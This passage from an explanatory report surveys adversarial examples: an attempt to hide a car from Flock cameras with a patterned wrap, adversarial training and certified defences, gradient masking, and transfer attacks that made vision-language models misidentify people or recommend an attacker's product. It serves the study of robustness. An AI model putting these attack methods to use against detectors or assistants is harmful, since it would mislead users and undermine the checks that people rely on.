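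The slow driving probably also helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, so each one had about six times as long to get one clear image as it would have had at 30 mph, when the same distance takes less than 4 seconds. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, although for four of them the team tested only one model.

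### A patterned car and roadside cameras

The American company Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that log passing cars for the police and private customers. *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026) puts the number in the United States at at least 135,000. The cameras read number plates, and Flock says they can also identify a car by features such as its make, colour, damage and roof rack.

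In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media tried to hide a 2009 Toyota Yaris from a Flock camera. They covered the car in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past the camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He claimed only that the software had not recognised the Yaris as a car, not that it was missing from the footage. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted at the time that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

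The video, released around the start of September, showed less favourable results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. It failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. By Swearingen's own account, the camera saves a picture only at 75% confidence or higher.

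One missed detection is not enough to estimate a success rate. It also does not show that the pattern caused the miss, because Carscoops mentions no comparison with a plain wrap over the same windows. A plain black wrap might have worked as well, since windows help both people and software recognize a car, and covering them removes a robust feature.

Swearingen had more evidence from digital tests. He says his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, in about 31 million tests, and that some of this software is used in systems associated with Flock's cameras. Those tests helped produce the patterns, so they are a poor guide to how well the patterns work on a camera he had not used in developing them. Fast Company (2026) describes his project, noRecognition, as a crowdfunded clothing brand, so he also has a commercial interest.

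People who object to the cameras have mostly used simpler methods than fooling the software. *Flock cameras are getting mobbed* (Brown, 2026) reports that opponents cut cameras down with an electric saw in upstate New York, threw paint on them in Oakland and rammed them with a truck in Idaho. Gilmer and colleagues' stop-sign example also involves an easier option than fooling the software.

### Hazards and harm

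A hazard is something that could lead to harm, and an incident is an event in which harm occurred. AudioHijack's success against commercial voice agents and the FlyTrap flights with commercial drones revealed hazards. The false wake-ups involve no attacker, but they are closer to incidents because people's private speech can leave the house without their consent.

Public records can blur the distinction between demonstrations and real attacks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and classes the events as incidents or hazards. One entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, covers a demonstration by researchers from China and Singapore. Its AI-generated explanation describes the harm as "realized or highly plausible" and classes the demonstration as an incident with direct harm,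 although the entry names no victim. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate how often criminals use adversarial examples.

None of the cases above is a confirmed malicious use of an adversarial example against the users of a vision or speech product. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because a successful one may leave little trace. A driver whose car fails to show a speed limit will probably blame the car, and a camera that misses a passing vehicle creates no record to investigate. A person whose voice assistant acts on a hidden command may take it for another false wake-up. Companies that discover an attack may have reasons not to disclose it.

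The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that few have happened if attacks are likely to be reported. If each attack had a 1% chance of being reported, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no reports after 100 attacks. If the chance were 50%, even ten attacks would almost certainly produce at least one report. The lack of reports is therefore more reassuring about attacks with conspicuous results, such as a crash that investigators examine or a large theft through a voice assistant, than about someone quietly evading a camera.

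## Repair attempts: what robust training and larger models change

If networks fail because they use fragile patterns, training that discourages those patterns should make them harder to fool. If they fail because they are too small or have seen too little data, larger models should do better without special training. Researchers have tried both remedies, and have also tried to clean the input, detect attacks and prove that no small change can alter a label.

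### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the weights stay fixed while a program searches, for each training picture, for a perturbation that raises the loss. In the outer step, the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common recipe to search for adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images. Each colour value may change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The search starts from a random change, then moves every value by 2 levels ten times, each time in whichever direction raises the loss. A value that would leave the allowed range stops at its limit. For example, a value of 100 that starts at 103 can move to 105, 107 and then 108 instead of 109. Ten moves could cross the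 whole allowed range of 16 levels, so the search can reach any value in that range from any random start.

The search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs more pictures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks partway through training and then falls. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers now add computer-generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their largest model on 300 million of them.

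### Results on the standard benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the top model in each ranking in July 2026, next to the most accurate ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust model, untouched pictures | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, untouched pictures |
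|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

For comparison, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures and 0% under attack. Changing the training goal therefore removes most of the weakness on this benchmark, as the account based on non-robust features predicts. But a quarter of the pictures are still misclassified under attack, even though the attack can make only small changes to them.

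On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the top robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%). Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ordinary ImageNet models in this comparison used an older training recipe, so the true loss there may be greater. These losses fit the theoretical trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but they don't prove that it is unavoidable for photographs.

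The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The lack of progress since then may partly reflect a lack of new entries.

### How far more computing could go

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether adversarial training only needed more computing power. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size and the number and quality of the pictures. Using these formulas, they trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under attack, about three percentage points above the previous record. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

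The formulas also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect generated pictures. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the record model used. The researchers estimated that 25,000 of the leading chips of the time would need 3,000 years to do this. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for this route to be practical.

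To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures their network had got wrong. On average, they got about 64% right. If people also correctly labelled every picture the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 pictures as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had made a horse, for instance, look like something else. Without the invalid pictures, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, so most of the gap remained. Three researchers who knew the study's purpose are a weak sample, but the result suggests that scoring 100% on this benchmark is neither possible nor desirable.

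### Why robust models have gradients that people can recognise

An ordinary network's gradient usually looks like noise when displayed as an image, while a robust network's gradient tends to show edges and parts of the object. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, adversarial training removes the weak features from the classifier, and so from its gradient. In a photograph, the patterns that survive this training have to be large or high in contrast, so people can see them.

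The same effect appears in successful attacks on robust models. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an adversarially trained digit classifier that Madry and colleagues attacked with increasingly large perturbations. The attack succeeded by changing the digit's visible shape. For example, it erased a piece of a 9's loop, so that the digit looked like a 4 or a 7.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used robust networks to alter photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Changes with a length of 30 shifted people's judgments of what the photographs showed, even when people saw them for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same length had no effect. Two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so an altered photograph was still much closer to its original than to a typical other photograph. But the changes were not tiny, since a length of 30 amounts to about 20 levels out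 of 255 per colour value.

These findings favour the view that ordinary networks use real but fragile patterns. Once training suppresses those patterns, the network depends more on patterns that people also use. If adversarial examples were only accidents in the shape of each network's boundary, removing them would not obviously make the network's gradients match human categories. Adversarial training's effect on superposition could also contribute, because fewer overlapping features would give a cleaner gradient.

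The match with human vision is far from complete. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned a given class at least 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise for an ordinary network and for one with 43% accuracy under attack. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer, but not of all ten classes.

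They also measured how many directions such pictures vary in, using

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions. Ten equal variances give a value of 10. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class scored about 10, pictures from the most robust networks about 250, and pictures from an ordinary network about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks are fragile because each class fills nearly all of the space of possible pictures, which leaves every picture close to every class.

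Across 18 networks, greater robustness went with pictures that varied in fewer directions. But random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, and an ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change to that noise, so the resulting pictures keep almost all of the original variation. The number of directions therefore partly measures how easily a network changes its answer, and is weak evidence about why small changes fool it.

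A closer resemblance to human vision does not reliably make a model robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models on 105 tests of performance and of similarity to human vision or behaviour, and found only a weak overall correlation between that similarity and accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Some methods prove that no perturbation within a certain distance can change the model's label, instead of testing the model with attacks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls this distance the certified radius.

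Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and lets the classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is zero for p = 0.5, 0.64 for p = 0.9, and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

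The proof is based on the arrangement of label regions that most helps an attacker. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the picture, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. The winning label loses votes fastest if its region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If 90% of the copies lie on the correct side, the centre is 1.28σ from this boundary, and a shift of that length puts half of the copies on the wrong side, which produces a tie. Any other arrangement loses votes more slowly, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

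Smoothing uses the same gap between random and chosen changes for defence. In a photograph with 150,528 numbers, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. Goodfellow and colleagues had failed to protect their digit classifier by training it on noise no larger than the attack, and smoothing succeeds partly because its noise is so much larger.

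The guarantee has several limits:

- **It covers only short distances.** Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, a length of 0.64 allows a change of less than half a level per colour value. The ImageNet benchmark allows 4 levels, which can add up to a length of about 6.
- **It does not cover most harmless-looking changes.** Stickers, patterned glasses, rotations and sideways shifts usually exceed the radius.
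- **It concerns stability, not truth.** If the smoothed classifier calls a cat a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will keep doing so after any small change.
- **It depends on sampling.** Nobody can test every noisy copy, so p is an estimate with a margin of error. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, a cautious estimate with 99.9% confidence is p = 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23 for σ = 0.5.

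Noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes each colour value by about half its full range. Less noise makes pictures easier to classify but reduces the guaranteed radius for a given p, so a larger guaranteed radius tends to mean lower accuracy.

Other methods directly calculate limits on a network's output. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test pictures for which a program proves that the model is robust. Accuracy under AutoAttack is never lower than certified accuracy, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two. The paper's networks have seven layers, far fewer than the top classifiers on RobustBench.

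### Why many other defences failed

Many defences clean the image before classification or try to detect an attack. These defences often stop existing attacks but fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

Defences often seem more robust than they are because of gradient masking. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a very small change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. But the image may be as close to the decision boundary as before, and an attacker can estimate the direction in another way, for example with a similar model that lacks the rounding step. Random steps in a defence also hide the direction, because the gradient differs from one run to the next, but averaging over many runs can reveal it. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the accuracy of many seemingly robust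 models dropped considerably when Croce and Hein tested them with AutoAttack.

A detector is also a model with a decision boundary, so an attacker who knows about it can look for a perturbation that misleads the classifier without triggering the detector. Attacks of this kind lowered the detection rate of the defence against AudioHijack.

A fair test must therefore include attacks designed for the particular defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which also includes using several kinds of attack and checking that each has run long enough. AutoAttack meets part of this standard. It combines two gradient searches with different goals, a search for the shortest path to the boundary, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. But its settings are fixed, so it cannot adapt to a new defence.

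Some recent defences expose that limit by giving a network extra "dummy" classes that correspond to no real object. A standard attack pushes the picture into a dummy class and stops, which does the defender no harm. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that AutoAttack therefore severely overestimates the robustness of such networks.

Comparing attacks can also show that a score is too high. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators, with neighbouring units pulling one another into step. They first trained it to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and then to name objects. It was not trained on adversarial examples, but its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures was 76.63% in a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 0.31%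 in the same test.

However, adversarial examples made for a separate ResNet-50 reduced the new network's accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should be able to do at least as much damage as one working from a different network, so the main test had missed successful attacks. The new network's true accuracy under attack is at most about 71% and could be much lower. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might reduce it further. Their other checks, including Square Attack, did not show the usual signs of gradient masking.

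### Do larger models still misread altered pictures?

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in words. The largest ones have learned from far more pictures than any ImageNet classifier and usually recognise far more objects, but slightly changed pictures still mislead them.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others. The researchers made the perturbations on openly available versions of CLIP with a basic gradient method, without access to the closed models' weights or designs. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or accept an unsuitable picture, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. In one example, a shopper asked which of three watches to buy, and an altered picture led the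 model to recommend the attacker's choice.

Zhang and colleagues note that perturbations designed to make a model break its rules transfer unreliably to other models, while those that change what it recognises transfer well. They attribute the difference to low-level visual representations that many models share. Similarly, shared encoders and less demanding goals help attacks on speech recognition systems transfer.

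In October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported examples from newer models, collected through ordinary web interfaces. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a picture of a buckle as a cat in a bathroom. For a picture of a bird, the answers shifted only partly, towards metallic or scissor-like objects. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples show that the models can fail in this way but not how often.

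*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 and found these closed models harder to fool than open ones, probably because they differ more from the models used to prepare the attacks. Newer versions may also be more resistant. In July 2026, *On Success and Simplicity* found that the small GPT-5 models resisted attacks transferred from other models better than the small GPT-4.1 models did. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained them to show whether size, data or a deliberate defence made the difference.

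The same study tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL by altering both a picture and its caption and asking the model whether they matched. The larger model was no harder to fool with the most effective of three older attacks, which succeeded 64.7% of the time against the version with 3 billion parameters and 66.6% of the time against the one with 7 billion.

Differences between model families can be much larger. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make small open models describe a picture chosen by the attacker. The success rate exceeded 45% for Granite-Vision at larger budgets, but stayed around 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may have a more robust design, or this attack may only have suited it badly. An attack built specifically for Phi-3.5-Vision would help to show which explanation is right.

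A broader comparison, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, estimated that ten times as much training data lowers attack success by about 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. If each tenfold increase in model size cut the rate by the same proportion, halving it would take almost five of them. The study's attacks used noise, masks and other damage rather than the worst possible small change, so it probably overstates how much size helps against the latter.

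Training CLIP on a very large collection of captioned pictures did not remove its weakness either. Salvatore and colleagues altered random noise until CLIP scored it at least 0.6 as a match for "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs usually score about 0.3 against simple captions like this. The method worked just as well with a caption of random letters.

Adversarial training can help large models too. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used altered pictures from the start of CLIP's training rather than briefly at the end. The resulting encoder was much more robust, and so were vision-language models built on it. But robustness to small changes does not ensure robustness to everyday variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a robust version of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most tests with naturally difficult pictures.

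### A property of the data, or a fault of present networks?

One explanation is that recognition systems are easily fooled because their training data contains fragile patterns and their training goal rewards using them. If so, a larger network trained with the same goal should stay fragile, while changing the goal should help. The results for CLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and adversarial training mostly fit this prediction. The transfer of attacks from open to closed models also fits.

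The other reading is that present networks and training methods are at fault. Human vision is both accurate and hard to fool with small changes, so such a system is possible. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which the data contained no fragile patterns. The two classes were points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on a million points made no errors on ten million new ones, yet misclassified points did exist. A boundary running between the spheres would have been perfectly robust, but the one the network learned crossed them in most directions.

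The oscillator network is more ambiguous evidence for better design. Habibi and colleagues changed each oscillator from two dimensions to four and kept the data and training schedule the same. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, while accuracy under attack fell from 76.63% to 0.03%. The design clearly matters, even if the 76.63% is an overestimate. But the four-dimensional network may have become more accurate by learning fragile patterns that the two-dimensional one could not use, as expected under the first reading.

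The two readings lead to different expectations about whether more computing can solve the problem. In 2018, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that, with any realistic amount of computing, gradient descent would keep producing "weird squiggles", irregularities that a capable adversary could find. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that Christiano may be right. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations for pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels suggests that he could be right in principle, but that the methods of 2024 would need far more computing than is feasible.
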